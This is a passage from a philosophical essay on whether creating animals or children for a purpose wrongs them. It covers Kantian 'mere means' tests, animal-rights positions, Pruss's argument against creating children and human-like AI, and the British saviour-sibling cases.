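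Matheny and Chan had a further objection that doesn't depend on any of this. Someone who wants more happy animals could spend the money on them directly. If pork is justified by adding contented lives, the same money may do more good spent on a shed of well-kept mice than on a pig, and nobody would have to kill the mice.

### A very large number of barely contented beings

Singer draws the same conclusion about land. If it is good to create happy beings, it seems good to have as many as the planet can hold, and it can hold far more mice than people. On the total view, we might have to make way for mice. A defender of meat could say that human happiness is worth more, but then we should grow plants on most of our farmland, because that would feed more people.

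Derek Parfit described the general problem in *Reasons and Persons* (1984). On the total view, however good the lives in a population are, some much larger population of barely worthwhile lives would be better. Parfit called this the repugnant conclusion. For example, ten billion people with excellent lives, each worth 100, have a total of one trillion. Two trillion people with lives only just worth living, each worth 1, have a total of two trillion, so on the total view theirs is the better world.

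Suppose a farmer can either keep 1,000 hens with 10 units of welfare each or crowd 12,000 hens into the same barn with 1 unit each. On the total view, the crowded barn is better because it contains 12,000 units of welfare rather than 10,000.

| | 1,000 hens | 12,000 hens |
|---|---|---|
| **Total if his estimates are right** | 10,000 | 12,000 |
| **Total if he has overrated each life by 2** | 8,000 | −12,000 |

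If the goal is to maximize total welfare, a farmer should crowd in more hens as long as each hen's life still contains more good than bad. But nobody can judge that balance precisely for a hen, and when lives are close to the line, a small error multiplied across many animals can turn an expected gain into a large loss.

Someone might accept replaceability and still hope to avoid the repugnant conclusion. Two well-known ways of avoiding it are to judge a population by its average welfare, or to say that a new life improves the world only if it is above some *critical level* higher than zero. John and Sebo note that either would change when adding farm animals is an improvement. If we measure welfare over whole lives, they also undo the equality between one pig and twenty. Here a year of contentment counts as 1, and the critical level is 1 for a whole life:

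| | One pig, ten years | Twenty pigs, six months each |
|---|---|---|
| **Total** | 10 | 10 |
| **Average per life** | 10 | 0.5 |
| **Total above the critical level** | 9 | −10 |

Any critical level above zero favours the long life, because twenty lives have to clear it instead of one.

Both alternatives have strange results. If every existing pig were in agony, adding pigs in slightly milder agony would raise the average and so count as an improvement. With a critical level of 1, breeding a pig to live contentedly for six months makes the world worse, even though the pig's life is good for the pig. Singer wrote in 2011 that nobody had yet found a theory of such choices that most philosophers thought even tolerably satisfactory.

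## Using a being merely as a means

Many people complain that a farmer is just using the pig, and no way of adding up welfare captures that complaint. Philosophers usually trace it to Kant, who says in the *Groundwork of the Metaphysics of Morals* (1785) that we must treat humanity, in ourselves and in other people, "always at the same time as an end, never merely as a means". Scholars call this rule the Formula of Humanity. Kant uses "humanity" to mean the capacity to set ends for oneself and act on rational principles.

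The rule allows people to use one another in some ways. A diner uses a waiter to get dinner, and the waiter uses the diner to get a tip. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Treating Persons as Means* adds the example of professors, who try out ideas on their students while the students use them to gain expertise. None of this is wrong, but a mugger's use of his victim is, so we need to know what distinguishes mere use from ordinary use.

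Samuel Kerstein says that we use someone when we do something to or with them to reach an end of ours, and intend their presence or participation to help. A pig farmer clearly uses pigs in this sense. A wheat farmer whose harvester kills mice doesn't use the mice, since he would do just as well if they weren't there. An usher who shoves a spectator aside to catch a falling child doesn't use the spectator, who is only in the way, and a runner who enjoys a stranger's singing as she passes doesn't use the singer. It is less clear whether creating someone can itself be a use of them, which is why Kavka had to revise Kant's rule to cover the slave child in his example.

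### Tests for mere use

Taking "merely" literally doesn't reliably identify wrongful acts. On this reading, we use someone merely as a means when we regard them as a tool and would do anything to them that suited us. Derek Parfit imagined a gangster who regards a barista this way but pays for his coffee and leaves. His attitude is ugly, but he does nothing wrong in buying the coffee. The literal reading also fails to cover some wrongs. A man who borrows money on a false promise might be unwilling to bankrupt the lender, so he doesn't regard the lender as a mere tool, but he still cheats him.

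Kant's own example is a false promise to repay a loan. Most of the rival tests come from his remark that the lender cannot possibly agree to the way the borrower is treating him, and so cannot share the end of the borrower's action.

Onora O'Neill bases her test on the lender's inability to agree. On her view, we use someone merely as a means if they can't consent to what we are doing, and they can consent only if they could stop or change it by refusing. Deception and coercion take this power away. A customer can't refuse a needless repair if he doesn't know that the repairman is lying. But a jogger who has collapsed can't refuse CPR from a passer-by either, and nobody thinks the passer-by does wrong. We could amend the test to condemn only people who themselves make their victim unable to consent, but then it would miss a thief who robs a man whom somebody else has drugged.

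Allen Wood, in *Kant's Ethical Thought* (1999), stresses that the lender can't share the borrower's end, which is to get money and never repay it. A lender could in principle want this too, so it is more plausible to say that he can't pursue it without giving up ends of his own, such as paying his rent. But on this reading the test condemns fair competition. Kerstein's *Treating Others Merely as Means* (2009) describes a tennis player who tries to win a tournament by beating her opponent. The opponent can't share that end while trying to win himself, but she does nothing wrong if she keeps to the rules.

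Christine Korsgaard instead argues that the lender can't share the end because the borrower hides what he is doing, which prevents the lender from choosing whether to contribute to it. Kerstein replies with a case in which young men get lost on a mountain and secretly follow another hiker down because they are too embarrassed to ask for help. They prevent him from choosing whether to guide them, but it seems harsh to say that they wrong him.

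Kerstein combines the tests. Roughly, someone uses another person merely as a means if she can't reasonably believe either that he can consent to the use or that he can share her end. The jogger can't consent to CPR, but she can share the end of staying alive. The tennis player's opponent can't share her end, but he agreed to play. Kerstein adds an exception for resisting people who are using someone merely as a means, so a victim may push one mugger into another to get away.

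Even this condition may apply to people who do nothing wrong. Suppose a baker notes the prices in a rival's window so that he can undercut her. She can't refuse because she doesn't know about it, and she can hardly share his end of taking her customers. If he is using her at all, his conduct seems to meet Kerstein's condition, even though it is ordinary business.

Kerstein also departs from Kant in holding that mere use is wrong only pro tanto, meaning that other moral considerations can outweigh its wrongness. He can therefore allow us to use one person without that person's agreement if doing so would save a million people from a nuclear attack. A review of his book *How to Treat Persons* in *Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews* objects that this gives up the systematic character that makes Kant's ethics attractive. The reviewer also doubts that we can define mere use in morally neutral terms,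 as Kerstein tries to do where he can.

### The limits a user accepts

In *How to Use Someone ‘Merely as a Means’* (2020), Kleingeld focuses on the user's reasoning rather than on what the other person can agree to. On her account, we use someone merely as a means if we use them for our own end without making that use conditional, as a matter of moral principle, on their genuine consent. Their consent is genuine only if they understand what we want them for and how we plan to use them, and agree without pressure or trickery.

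Kleingeld's account explains why consent sometimes makes no difference. In one example, a genocidal dictator picks people for dangerous medical experiments that will benefit the rest of humanity. One of them, a convinced utilitarian, sincerely agrees to take part because he thinks the benefits outweigh his agony. The dictator was going to use him whether or not he agreed. Kleingeld says the dictator uses him merely as a means, just as she uses the others, because his consent played no part in her decision. The same is true of a master whose slave happens to like the day's work.

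Kleingeld denies that her account condemns the passer-by who revives the jogger. He gives the jogger CPR to save her life, so in Kleingeld's view he isn't using her. A man who roams the parks looking for people to revive because he wants to be famous is using her, and merely as a means. But it is still permissible for him to revive her, because only his reasoning is wrong.

Fahmy (2022), in *Never Merely as a Means*, thinks this answer is too easy. The passer-by presses on the jogger's chest, and Kleingeld says elsewhere that using someone's body counts as using the person. Fahmy also cites Japa Pallikkathayil's example of looking out of the window to see whether people in the street are wearing coats, so you can decide whether you need one. You use these people without their consent, and wouldn't think to ask for it, but you do nothing wrong.

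Fahmy concludes that consent matters only when we owe someone a duty from which they can release us. For example, your neighbour may take your bicycle only if you lend it to him. Other duties hold regardless of consent. Fahmy thinks that we may not kill a healthy person to serve our own purposes, or treat him as our inferior, even with his permission. On her account, we use someone merely as a means when using them violates a duty we owe them. The people in the street probably have no claim against our glancing at their coats. The passer-by has a duty to help the jogger, so he doesn't wrong her by helping. Someone who agrees to become a slave can't release his master from the duty to respect him.

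This avoids the counterexamples, but it means we can't work out what we owe people by asking whether we are using them merely as means, because we need to know what we owe them first. Fahmy accepts this and thinks we should derive our duties from the other half of Kant's formula, which requires us to treat humanity as an end.

### Beings that cannot consent

The consent tests give strange results for animals. A dog can want to go for a walk, but it can't consent to anything. *Interdisciplinary Animal Research Ethics* cites Richard Healey and Angie Pepper, who argue that animals can't form the complex intentions needed to waive a right. If Kleingeld's rule covered donkeys, anyone who rode one up a hill would be using it merely as a means, because the rider couldn't make the ride conditional on the donkey's consent.

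When doctors collect cord blood from a baby conceived to save her brother, they use her without her consent, which she can't give, but hardly anyone thinks they wrong her. Using people who can't consent can still wrong them, though. *Surrogate consent to non-beneficial research* warns that when a study won't benefit such people, researchers risk using them merely for the benefit of others.

Fahmy's account handles these cases better, because a being can have claims on us without being able to waive them. She says we should protect unconscious or drunk people from immediate harm, much as we protect children. Her account could cover a donkey too, but only if we owe duties to donkeys.

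Kant thought we have no duties to animals themselves. In his lectures on ethics, he discusses a man who shoots his dog because it can no longer earn its keep. The man breaks no duty to the dog, but he damages the kindness in himself that he ought to show to other people. In *The Metaphysics of Morals*, Kant adds that we should kill animals quickly and painlessly, not work them beyond their strength, and be grateful to an old horse or dog for its long service, as if it were a member of the household. He also condemns agonising experiments done out of mere curiosity when there are other ways to get the result. These demanding standards would condemn the shepherd who shot her old sheepdog, but Kant thinks she would be failing in a duty to herself, not to the dog.

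*The problem of the Kantian line* applies this kind of argument to small children, who also lack the rational capacities that Kant had in mind. The paper also argues that children matter for their own sake as beings who are about to become persons, but this second argument doesn't apply to pigs.

Kant's account of indirect duties, on which cruelty to animals is wrong because it coarsens us, seems to get the explanation backwards. Kicking a dog coarsens a man because he has to ignore its pain, which ought to have stopped him. If the dog's pain gave him no reason to stop, ignoring it would be no worse for his character than ignoring a squeaky door.

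Tom Regan argues in *The Case for Animal Rights* (1983) that we owe duties to animals directly. He calls an animal a *subject-of-a-life* if it has desires, perceptions, memories, some sense of its own future and a life that can go well or badly for it. He is confident that this includes normal mammals aged a year or more. All such animals, he argues, have equal inherent value, which doesn't depend on how happy or useful they are. He objects that utilitarians value animals only as receptacles for pleasure. Farmers and laboratories treat them as renewable resources, as if the next pig made up for the loss of the last one, and he thinks this would be disrespectful even if the pigs were contented.

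The strongest complaint against Regan is that he never makes clear what inherent value is. Mary Anne Warren pointed out that he mostly tells us what it doesn't depend on, and she questioned why every creature above a certain level of mental complexity should have it fully and equally. This vagueness makes his theory hard to apply to uses that do no harm. A farmer who shears a sheep gently and keeps it until it dies of old age isn't treating it as a receptacle for pleasure, but he is treating it as a source of wool. Regan's theory doesn't make clear whether that alone fails to respect the sheep.

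In *Fellow Creatures* (2018), Korsgaard argues that Kant's own theory requires us to count animals morally. She says a being can be an end in itself in two senses. We may have to respect its choices, which makes sense only if it is rational, or we may have to treat what is good for it as worth pursuing for its own sake. When you go to the dentist with toothache, you assume that relieving the pain is worth doing and that other people shouldn't stop you without good reason. The pain matters because your life can go well or badly for you, not because you are rational, since it would be just as bad if you lost the ability to reason. A dog's life can also go well or badly for it, so you can't consistently say that your good matters and the dog's doesn't.

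A more traditional Kantian can resist the last step. When you claim that your toothache matters, you are addressing people who could make the same claim on you. Consistency might require you to listen only to others who make such claims, and dogs don't make them. Korsgaard can reply that the claim is about your good as an animal, and that dogs have a good of the same kind. Her opponent will say that a claim can be about your toothache and still get its authority from your capacity to reason. I see no decisive argument on either side, but someone who already believes that a dog's pain matters for the dog's sake doesn't need to settle the point before asking how people may use dogs.

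Korsgaard argues in *Interacting with Animals* (2011) that we may use animals only in ways they would plausibly consent to if they could. The arrangement should be fair, benefit both sides and let the animal live something like its own kind of life. She thinks keeping dogs as companions or to help disabled people might meet this test, and perhaps even keeping animals for wool, milk or eggs. On her view, killing animals young for food fails it, because they wouldn't agree to that.

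Imagined consent is a risky standard, though. Parfit says that we don't use a person merely as a means if he would have sufficient reason to agree, and he thinks that saving five lives might be sufficient reason to agree to die. This seems to let a surgeon kill a healthy patient for his organs even while the patient begs for his life. With animals, we would also have to imagine a sheep that could consent, which would be unlike any real sheep. Angela Martin suggests paying attention instead to assent and dissent, which doctors already look for in children too young to consent. A dog that can't consent to a job can still show dissent by backing away from the harness.

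### Guide dogs, pets and sheep kept for wool

Suppose a charity breeds a Labrador as a guide dog and trains her with food and praise. She works for eight years with a blind man who is fond of her, then retires to live with his sister. A family keeps a cat for company. A smallholder shears his sheep carefully, sells the wool and lets them grow old. Nobody kills any of these animals to save money, and none of them obviously suffers.

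Gary Francione, a legal scholar, would still end all three practices. He argues mainly that the law makes these animals property. When an owner's interests conflict with those of an animal he owns, Francione says, the owner's will nearly always win, however many welfare laws there are. He concludes that animals need the right not to be property. He also objects to the dependence that domestication creates, since a pet relies on its owner to decide when it eats and whether it goes outside. In *The case against pets* (2016), he and Anna Charlton, who live with rescued dogs, say they would let dogs die out even if every dog could have a home as loving as theirs. They think we should look after the domestic animals that exist now and breed no more.

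The argument about property is strong against farming, where the owner makes a living from the animal, but weaker against the family with the cat. If the law forbade the family to neglect the cat, or to have her killed while she was healthy, owning her would be quite like having custody of a child. Dependence is not obviously degrading either, since many people depend on others for their whole lives.

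Alasdair Cochrane defends a much more permissive view in *Animal Rights Without Liberation* (2012). He thinks rights protect interests, and that sentient animals have an interest in not suffering and in continuing to live, so he opposes painful experiments and killing animals for meat. But he argues that most animals have no basic interest in liberty. People can object to someone else running their lives, even if they are comfortable, because they can form, revise and act on their own idea of how to live. A sheep can't do this, so penning it up is bad for the sheep only if it causes distress or keeps the sheep from something it would enjoy. Cochrane therefore thinks there is nothing wrong in itself with owning a dog or selling a sheep's wool.

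Animals do care about making some choices for themselves. A cat shut in a room may become frustrated, for example, and Cochrane can count that frustration as a harm. It is harder for him to explain what would be wrong with training the Labrador so intensively that she had no life outside her work, provided she seemed content. One might think that her handlers had taken too much from her even if she never missed having such a life.

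In *Zoopolis* (2011), Sue Donaldson and Will Kymlicka argue that we owe domestic animals full membership in our society because people brought them into it and bred them to live in it. These animals should count as fellow citizens, with rights to live among us, receive medical care and have some influence over the rules they live under. A sheep can have this influence by showing people who know it well what it likes and dislikes. Donaldson and Kymlicka compare this to how people with severe intellectual disabilities can take part in public life through those they trust.

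Citizens also contribute, so Donaldson and Kymlicka think animals may too. The smallholder may sell his wool if shearing is good for his sheep and he doesn't push them to produce more. Donaldson and Kymlicka worry about commercial pressure, because a keeper who depends on the money will be tempted to ask more of the animals than is fair. They are also wary of using guide dogs, since long training can shape a dog to serve human purposes instead of building on what she enjoys.

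| | Francione | Cochrane | Donaldson and Kymlicka |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Guide dog** | Breed no more | Permissible if she doesn't suffer | Doubtful if training dominates her life |
| **Family cat** | Care for her, but breed no more | Permissible if she lives well | Permissible if she is treated as a member of society |
| **Sheep kept for wool** | Care for them, but breed no more | Permissible without suffering or killing | Permissible if the terms are fair |

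The weakness in their proposal is that the person who interprets the sheep's wishes may also sell its wool. Parents interpret for their babies too, but they don't usually earn their living from them. A vet or inspector with no stake in the wool could help, though she would know the sheep less well.

Wool can also sound more innocent than it is. Shearing is good for a modern sheep because its fleece keeps growing, but breeders produced that trait. Commercial farmers usually sell most of the male lambs for meat and send older sheep to slaughter when they are no longer worth keeping. A smallholder who lets all his sheep grow old has to feed many that earn him nothing.

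### When use is not mere use

Kleingeld is right that the limits a user accepts matter. When we use a person, the limit should be that person's genuine consent, and Fahmy gives good reason to think that some treatment is wrong even with consent. It is harder to say whether a person may consent to a life of service, because Kant thought we owe it to ourselves not to be servile.

Since an animal can't consent, its good can set the limit on how we use it. The use has to be compatible with the animal's whole life going well, not just with how it feels while working. The guide dog can meet this condition, since she may enjoy her work and still have time to run about with other dogs. Each task doesn't have to benefit her, as long as the work leaves her with a good life and doesn't sacrifice any serious interest of hers. The farmer's use of the pig fails the condition because it requires the pig's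 early death, and the laboratory's use of the mouse fails because it requires the mouse to have a tumour. Collecting a baby's cord blood easily meets the condition. Taking her bone marrow is a closer case, since the operation isn't for her health, though growing up with her brother may be good for her.

The animal's reluctance must also count. We can reasonably ignore a dog's protests at the vet's because the treatment is for the dog, but that justification doesn't apply when the dog is working for us. If the Labrador cowers whenever she sees the harness, the charity should find her another home, even though it has spent a lot on training her.

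Someone who uses a being also has to keep to these limits when doing so is against their interests. A farmer who gives his hens nests only because calm hens lay more eggs is like Kleingeld's man in the park, who does the right thing for a bad reason. The hens are as well off as they would be with a kinder farmer, but he would switch to cages if they became more profitable.

Meeting these conditions doesn't guarantee that a use is permissible, since someone might still object to how a breeder produced the animal. And if Kerstein is right that using a being merely as a means is only pro tanto wrong, a great enough benefit might justify a use that fails the conditions.

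If the shepherd always intended to shoot her sheepdog once it stopped being useful, the dog's good never limited what she was prepared to do. On Kleingeld's approach, she was using it merely as a means all along, even though she seemed to treat it well and did nothing to harm it while it could work.

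## Whether the purpose of creation matters

A shepherd who breeds a working dog decides its purpose before it exists, so it is hard to see how that decision could wrong the dog. But if parents told their daughter that they had conceived her only to get a kidney for her brother, she would probably feel that they had wronged her from the start, not just on the day of the operation.

Cholbi (2017), answering a reader's question on the website AskPhilosophers, explains why Kant's rule seems not to apply to the decision to have a child. The rule protects the capacity to choose one's own ends. Neither a newborn nor a child not yet conceived has that capacity, so parents who have a baby to make themselves happy can't be treating it merely as a means. Cholbi points out that this reasoning implies nobody can wrong a baby, which can't be right. He suggests that an act can wrong someone who lacks the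 relevant capacity at the time. If a doctor injects an unconscious woman on Monday with a drug that will cause her great pain when she wakes on Tuesday, he wrongs her, even though she can't feel pain on Monday.

Cholbi admits that the woman, unlike a being not yet created, exists on Monday. But an act can wrong someone who doesn't exist yet. If a man buries a bomb under a school with a ten-year timer and it kills a six-year-old girl, he wronged her by something he did before her parents conceived her. It is less clear that a motive can wrong someone who doesn't exist yet, because the bomb makes the girl worse off, whereas her parents' reasons for having her may make no difference to how her life goes.

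### Pruss's argument against having a purpose

The philosopher Pruss (2021), in *Kantian antinatalism*, sets out an argument on which nearly all parents are in trouble. (Antinatalism is the view that it is wrong to have children.) It runs roughly as follows:

1. To decide rationally to have a child, you need a purpose for the child's existence.
2. To have a purpose for another person's existence, however good, is to treat that person as a means rather than as an end.
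3. Treating a person that way is wrong.
4. So it is wrong to decide to have a child.

Pruss thinks having children is permissible, so he avoids the argument's conclusion by denying its first step. If you promise someone a scarf, the promise gives you a reason to knit it, even if you have no purpose for the scarf itself. Similarly, a couple might have a duty to try for a child, perhaps because God commands it, and could act on that duty without having a purpose for the child. Pruss concedes that few people apart from Catholics, Orthodox Jews and optimistic utilitarians believe in such a duty.

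This solution implies that it is fine for a couple to have a baby because they think they are obliged to, but that it may be wrong for a couple to have one because they want someone to love. This is odd, because most children would rather have the second couple as parents.

In *We should not make human-like AI*, Pruss (2026) applies the argument to artificial persons. He argues that we make artefacts to serve our purposes, so anyone who makes a person as an artefact treats that person as a mere means. He thinks this is true even if the makers' only purpose is that the artificial person should live its own free life, because they would still be imposing a purpose on it. He also objects that even if the makers set an artificial person free, it would be almost impossible to stop other people from enslaving it. Finally, he argues that because an artificial person would be cheap to keep running,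 we would have a duty to keep it running indefinitely, and later generations would inherit that duty. These last two objections concern what happens after the person is created, and they do not depend on the argument about purpose.

If the engineers act wrongly by creating someone because they want that person to have a free life, then ordinary parents seem to act wrongly too, since they often have the same motive. Pruss would presumably say that parents can act from duty instead. But an engineer who had promised a colleague to build an artificial person would have the same kind of duty as the knitter, and his promise would hardly make building the person more acceptable. Pruss could answer that nobody is bound by a promise to do something wrong, but that assumes building the person is wrong, which is what the argument was supposed to establish.

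The first commenter on Pruss's 2021 post objected to the second and third steps because Kant forbids only treating people *merely* as means. Parents may therefore have a purpose for their child as long as they also treat the child as an end. Kavka's rule about creating people also allows mixed motives.

The second step has a further problem. A surgeon may save a man's life so that he can see his grandchildren grow up. She has a purpose for his continued existence, but she isn't using him, because the purpose is his own good. Pruss might say that the patient already has aims that the surgeon can serve, and an unconceived child has none. But parents can hope that their child will find aims of her own, and that hope doesn't oblige her to do anything.

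Someone could go further and say that only the later treatment matters, never the purpose. The gangster who thinks of the barista as a tool does nothing wrong in buying coffee, and perhaps parents who have a child for bad reasons likewise do nothing wrong if they raise the child well. To test this, we need cases where the parents' purpose is unusually clear.

### How doctors select a saviour sibling

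A saviour sibling is a child conceived partly to donate tissue to a sick brother or sister. *Pre-implantation tissue typing (PTT)*, a patient page from the Human Fertilisation and Embryology Authority (HFEA), which licenses British fertility clinics, lists several blood disorders for which parents may consider this, including beta thalassaemia, Fanconi's anaemia and Diamond Blackfan anaemia. The best treatment for these disorders is usually a transplant of stem cells from a donor with matching tissue, ideally a close relative.

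In the early cases, embryologists removed a cell from each embryo about three days after in vitro fertilisation, when it had between six and ten. They tested the cell for the family's disease, if it was hereditary, and then for its tissue type. A full sibling has a one in four chance of being a match. If both parents carry a recessive disease such as beta thalassaemia, each embryo has a three in four chance of escaping it. The share of embryos that are both healthy and a match is therefore, on average:

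¾ × ¼ = 3/16

That is fewer than one in five, and many implanted embryos never become babies. Doctors would otherwise throw the umbilical cord away, but a surgeon has to draw bone marrow from the child's bones under anaesthetic.

### The Nashes, the Hashmis and the Whitakers

The first well-known saviour sibling was Adam Nash, born in Colorado in August 2000. His six-year-old sister Molly had Fanconi's anaemia. *Has Molecular Eugenics Arrived?* (Catholic Medical Quarterly, 2000) reports that their parents' first four attempts failed, and that on the fifth only one of 15 embryos was suitable. When Adam was about five weeks old, Molly was in hospital recovering from a transplant of his cord blood cells. She went home in January.

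In Britain, Raj and Shahana Hashmi's son, Zain, had beta thalassaemia and needed regular blood transfusions. They conceived another child naturally, hoping for a match, but the baby, Haris, was healthy but unable to be a donor for Zain. A worldwide search for a donor also failed. In December 2001 the HFEA agreed that their clinic could test embryos for tissue type. *Selecting Saviour Siblings* (Sheldon and Wilkinson, 2004) lists the eight conditions the HFEA set for such cases. Among other things, the embryos themselves had to be at risk of the disease, the parents had to have explored every other treatment, the sick person could not be a parent, and the doctors had to intend to take only cord blood.

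Michelle and Jayson Whitaker did not meet one of those conditions. Their son Charlie had Diamond Blackfan anaemia, but his case was not hereditary, so another child would have had only the ordinary risk of five to seven in a million. The HFEA turned them down, so they went to a clinic in Chicago. Their son Jamie, a perfect match for Charlie, was born in June 2003.

Meanwhile, a campaign group called Comment on Reproductive Ethics had taken the HFEA to court over the Hashmis. The Human Fertilisation and Embryology Act 1990 let the HFEA license treatment to help women "carry children", and the group argued that tissue typing did not do this. The High Court agreed in 2002, but the Court of Appeal overturned its ruling the next year, reasoning that Mrs Hashmi wanted to carry a child only if it could save Zain. The case note *Pre-implantation Genetic Diagnosis* criticises the appeal decision,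 arguing that tissue typing does not treat any condition of the mother's and serves only a third party.

In *Quintavalle v Human Fertilisation and Embryology Authority* (2005), five judges in the House of Lords unanimously sided with the HFEA. As BioNews' *What the House of Lords Hashmi ruling really means* explains, they decided only that Parliament had left choices about creating a child as a donor to the HFEA. They did not rule on whether creating one is wrong. The commentary adds that if the ruling had gone the other way, Mrs Hashmi could still lawfully have conceived repeatedly and ended each pregnancy that wasn't a match. By the time of the ruling, the couple had had six unsuccessful IVF attempts, according to the BMJ's *Law lords give the go ahead for creation of "saviour siblings"*.

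The HFEA had already reversed its position on cases like the Whitakers'. In *New Guidance on Preimplantation Tissue Typing*, Baldwin (2004) told clinics that the embryo no longer had to be at risk itself, and that it might be acceptable to plan on using the child's bone marrow. Parliament then gave tissue typing a firmer legal basis in the *Human Fertilisation and Embryology Act 2008* (2008), which allows a clinic to get a licence to look for a match if a sibling has a serious condition that cord blood, bone marrow or other tissue could treat. The Act excludes whole organs, and families still need the HFEA's approval case by case.

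Parliament set the legal limit according to what parents hope to take from the child, rather than whether they want the child for its own sake, which officials could not easily find out.

### The child as a commodity

Sheldon and Wilkinson quote Vivienne Nathanson's worry that a saviour sibling would be "a commodity rather than a person". *Ethics of using preimplantation genetic diagnosis to select a stem cell donor* (Boyle and Savulescu, 2001) argues that this kind of objection misreads Kant by leaving out the word "merely" from his rule against treating people merely as means, and Sheldon and Wilkinson agree. The Hashmis and the Whitakers both said they wanted another baby anyway.

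Sheldon and Wilkinson add that people have children for many ulterior reasons. Parents who have a second child as a playmate for the first are also using one child to benefit another, and nobody scrutinises their motives. Saving a life is no more instrumental a purpose than providing company. This is a good reply to anyone who thinks that a child created to be useful must be a commodity. It doesn't show that every useful purpose is equally harmless, because a playmate usually enjoys the role and a child created for another purpose may not.

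The HFEA defended treating the two families differently by arguing that testing benefited the Hashmis' future child, by sparing it the disease, but would do nothing for the Whitakers'. Sheldon and Wilkinson think this is confused. The test selects a healthy embryo rather than curing a sick one, so the chosen embryo would have been just as healthy without it. At most, the chosen embryo gains a life, and the Whitakers' embryo gained that too. If doctors could test only embryos that stood to benefit, they would have to stop testing altogether, because the embryos they discard don't benefit.

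Sheldon and Wilkinson also say that a saviour sibling would otherwise never have existed, so we can't object for the child's sake unless its life would be worse than no life. This is the existence argument again, and parents who planned to take a kidney from a two-year-old could use it too. The case for the Hashmis is better without it, since using cord blood does the baby no harm, and a couple who go to such lengths for one child will probably look after another.

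The complaint about commodities is stronger when applied to the embryos that don't match. Pruss believes that embryos are persons. On that view, a clinic that discards a healthy embryo because it can't be a donor is rejecting a person for being useless, which is perhaps the clearest way to value someone only as a means. People who think an eight-cell embryo has no moral status will reply that the clinic hasn't rejected anyone.

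### How donor children fare

A saviour sibling who gives only cord blood runs the same physical risks as any other child born after embryo testing. The HFEA says the evidence so far shows that tissue typing is safe for mother and baby, but clinics do it so rarely that there is much less evidence than for other treatments. There is also too little data to say reliably how often the older child gets better.

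The effect on the child's feelings is harder to predict. Opponents fear that a girl will be hurt to learn that her parents chose her to save her brother. Sheldon and Wilkinson reply that she may be proud of having saved him, and that a non-matching child born into a bereaved family might be less happy than she is. They admit that settling this would take substantial evidence, which they don't offer.

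Donating to a brother or sister can be a strain on a child. *The policy statement of the American academy of pediatrics*, a paper about adapting American guidelines for Britain, reports a study in which about a third of sibling donors felt that doctors and relatives had limited their chance to say no. In another study, donors were more anxious and had lower self-esteem than siblings who hadn't donated. Tissue type is largely a matter of luck, so the two groups shouldn't differ much to begin with, which makes it more likely that donating caused the difference. The paper also mentions long-term benefits, including closer families.

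How donor siblings fare depends a lot on whether the transplant works. *Audit of Psychosocial and Palliative Care Support for Children*, a study of New Zealand's national transplant centre, cites research in which donors had higher self-esteem and were more satisfied with life after a successful transplant, but could feel guilty and blame themselves if the sick child died. The centre had offered psychological support to only 14 siblings, or 9%. Of the three donors whose recipient brother or sister had died, only one had been offered support.

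Three bereaved children at one hospital are too few to show how such donors generally cope. The broader findings are about donating, whatever the parents' reasons for having the child, so they don't show whether knowing that you were conceived as a donor makes it more painful. They also have little bearing on a child who gave only cord blood at birth, unless the child is later asked to donate marrow.

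### From cord blood to a kidney

*Born to donate*, a paper about regulation in Latin America, warns that a saviour sibling may face repeated marrow transplants or even give up an organ. Suppose that a couple conceive a daughter to save her brother, and vary only what they plan to do:

| The parents' plan | What it costs her | Is it permissible? |
|---|---|---|
| Cord blood at birth | Nothing | Yes |
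| Marrow several times in early childhood | Anaesthetics, pain and perhaps fear | Doubtful, and less so the more often they do it |
| A kidney at the age of three | A major operation and the permanent loss of an organ | No |
| Cord blood, then giving her up | Her family | Not without a good home waiting for her |

In the first three rows, the parents have the same purpose and may love their daughter equally. Only what they take from her differs, so that must explain the different verdicts. We can check this by keeping the treatment fixed and changing the purpose. If the parents had conceived her by accident and thought of the kidney later, taking it from her at three would be no better.

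Bone marrow donation is the hard case. Sheldon and Wilkinson note that doctors routinely take marrow from children who happen to match a sick sibling, on the ground that keeping the sibling alive is in the donor's own interests. That may justify one operation, but it becomes less convincing with each repetition, and the standard should be no lower for a girl whose parents conceived her as a donor. If anything, it should be stricter, and someone else should speak for her, because parents who have staked so much on her marrow are badly placed to decide when she has given enough.

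The couple who have a daughter for her cord blood and then give her up seem to present a different problem. Taking the blood did her no harm, and she might do very well with adoptive parents. Another couple might have had a baby out of love and given it up after losing their home, and the two children's lives could go equally well. Yet we judge the couples very differently, and only their purposes seem to explain why.

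But a surrogate mother also carries a child she plans to hand over, and many people see nothing wrong in that, because another couple is waiting for the baby. So planning to part with a child isn't always wrong. The donor's parents did wrong by making no provision for her beyond the day they got what they wanted. If they had found her a loving family before they conceived her, the case would be much less disturbing, though she might still be hurt when she learned the story.

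### When a motive makes the creation wrong

But the treatment doesn't explain everything. Suppose a man fathers a son intending to have a surgeon take the boy's heart for his older brother. When the baby is born, the father can't go through with it, and he brings the boy up kindly. He still did wrong by conceiving a child whose life depended on the father changing his mind, much as a drunk driver does wrong even if he gets home without hitting anyone.

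Like Kavka's couple, he took on a duty of care that he already planned to break, and that was wrong whatever happened afterwards. This explains how a purpose can make an act of creation wrong before there is anybody to use, and why a less admirable motive need not. A couple might not want another baby and conceive one only to save their son, but be parents who would look after the child conscientiously whether or not it could help him. Under Kavka's rule, their act seems wrong because they want the child merely as a means. Their daughter might well be sad to find out why she was conceived. But they mean to give her everything that parents owe, and it is hard to believe that they ought to have let their son die instead.

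So it helps to ask what a creator would do if the being he created turned out to be no use to him. The Hashmis had faced a version of this question before they went to the HFEA. They conceived Haris hoping he could save Zain, and he was no less their son when it turned out that he couldn't.

The same question helps with animals, who can't be hurt by learning why someone bred them. Suppose one breeder raises Labradors only to sell. She picks healthy parents, checks the buyers' homes and takes back any dog that an owner can't keep. Another breeds a flat-faced pug for company. He adores it, but it can barely breathe. The pug has more grounds for complaint than the Labradors, even though its breeder wasn't trying to make money from it.

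The breeder's purpose can matter if her Labradors don't sell. A puppy still unsold at six months is only an expense to a breeder who wanted the money, whereas a man who wanted a companion has no reason to get rid of his dog. If she would keep the puppy or find it a home at a loss, her commercial purpose has done it no harm. If she would have it put down, she was prepared to kill healthy dogs when she bred the litter, and she did wrong even if every puppy sold. Egg producers can't even hope to avoid the killing, since they know before any chicks hatch that they will kill the males.

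## Weighing human benefits against harm to the created

A laboratory that breeds a mouse to grow tumours can admit that the tumour is bad for the mouse and argue that the chance of helping patients is worth it, without claiming that the mouse gains anything. Defending the experiment this way is more candid than using the existence argument, but it requires much more evidence. Someone has to judge how badly the mouse will suffer, how likely the experiment is to help anyone, and how much a mouse's pain counts against a patient's.

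### Replace, reduce, refine

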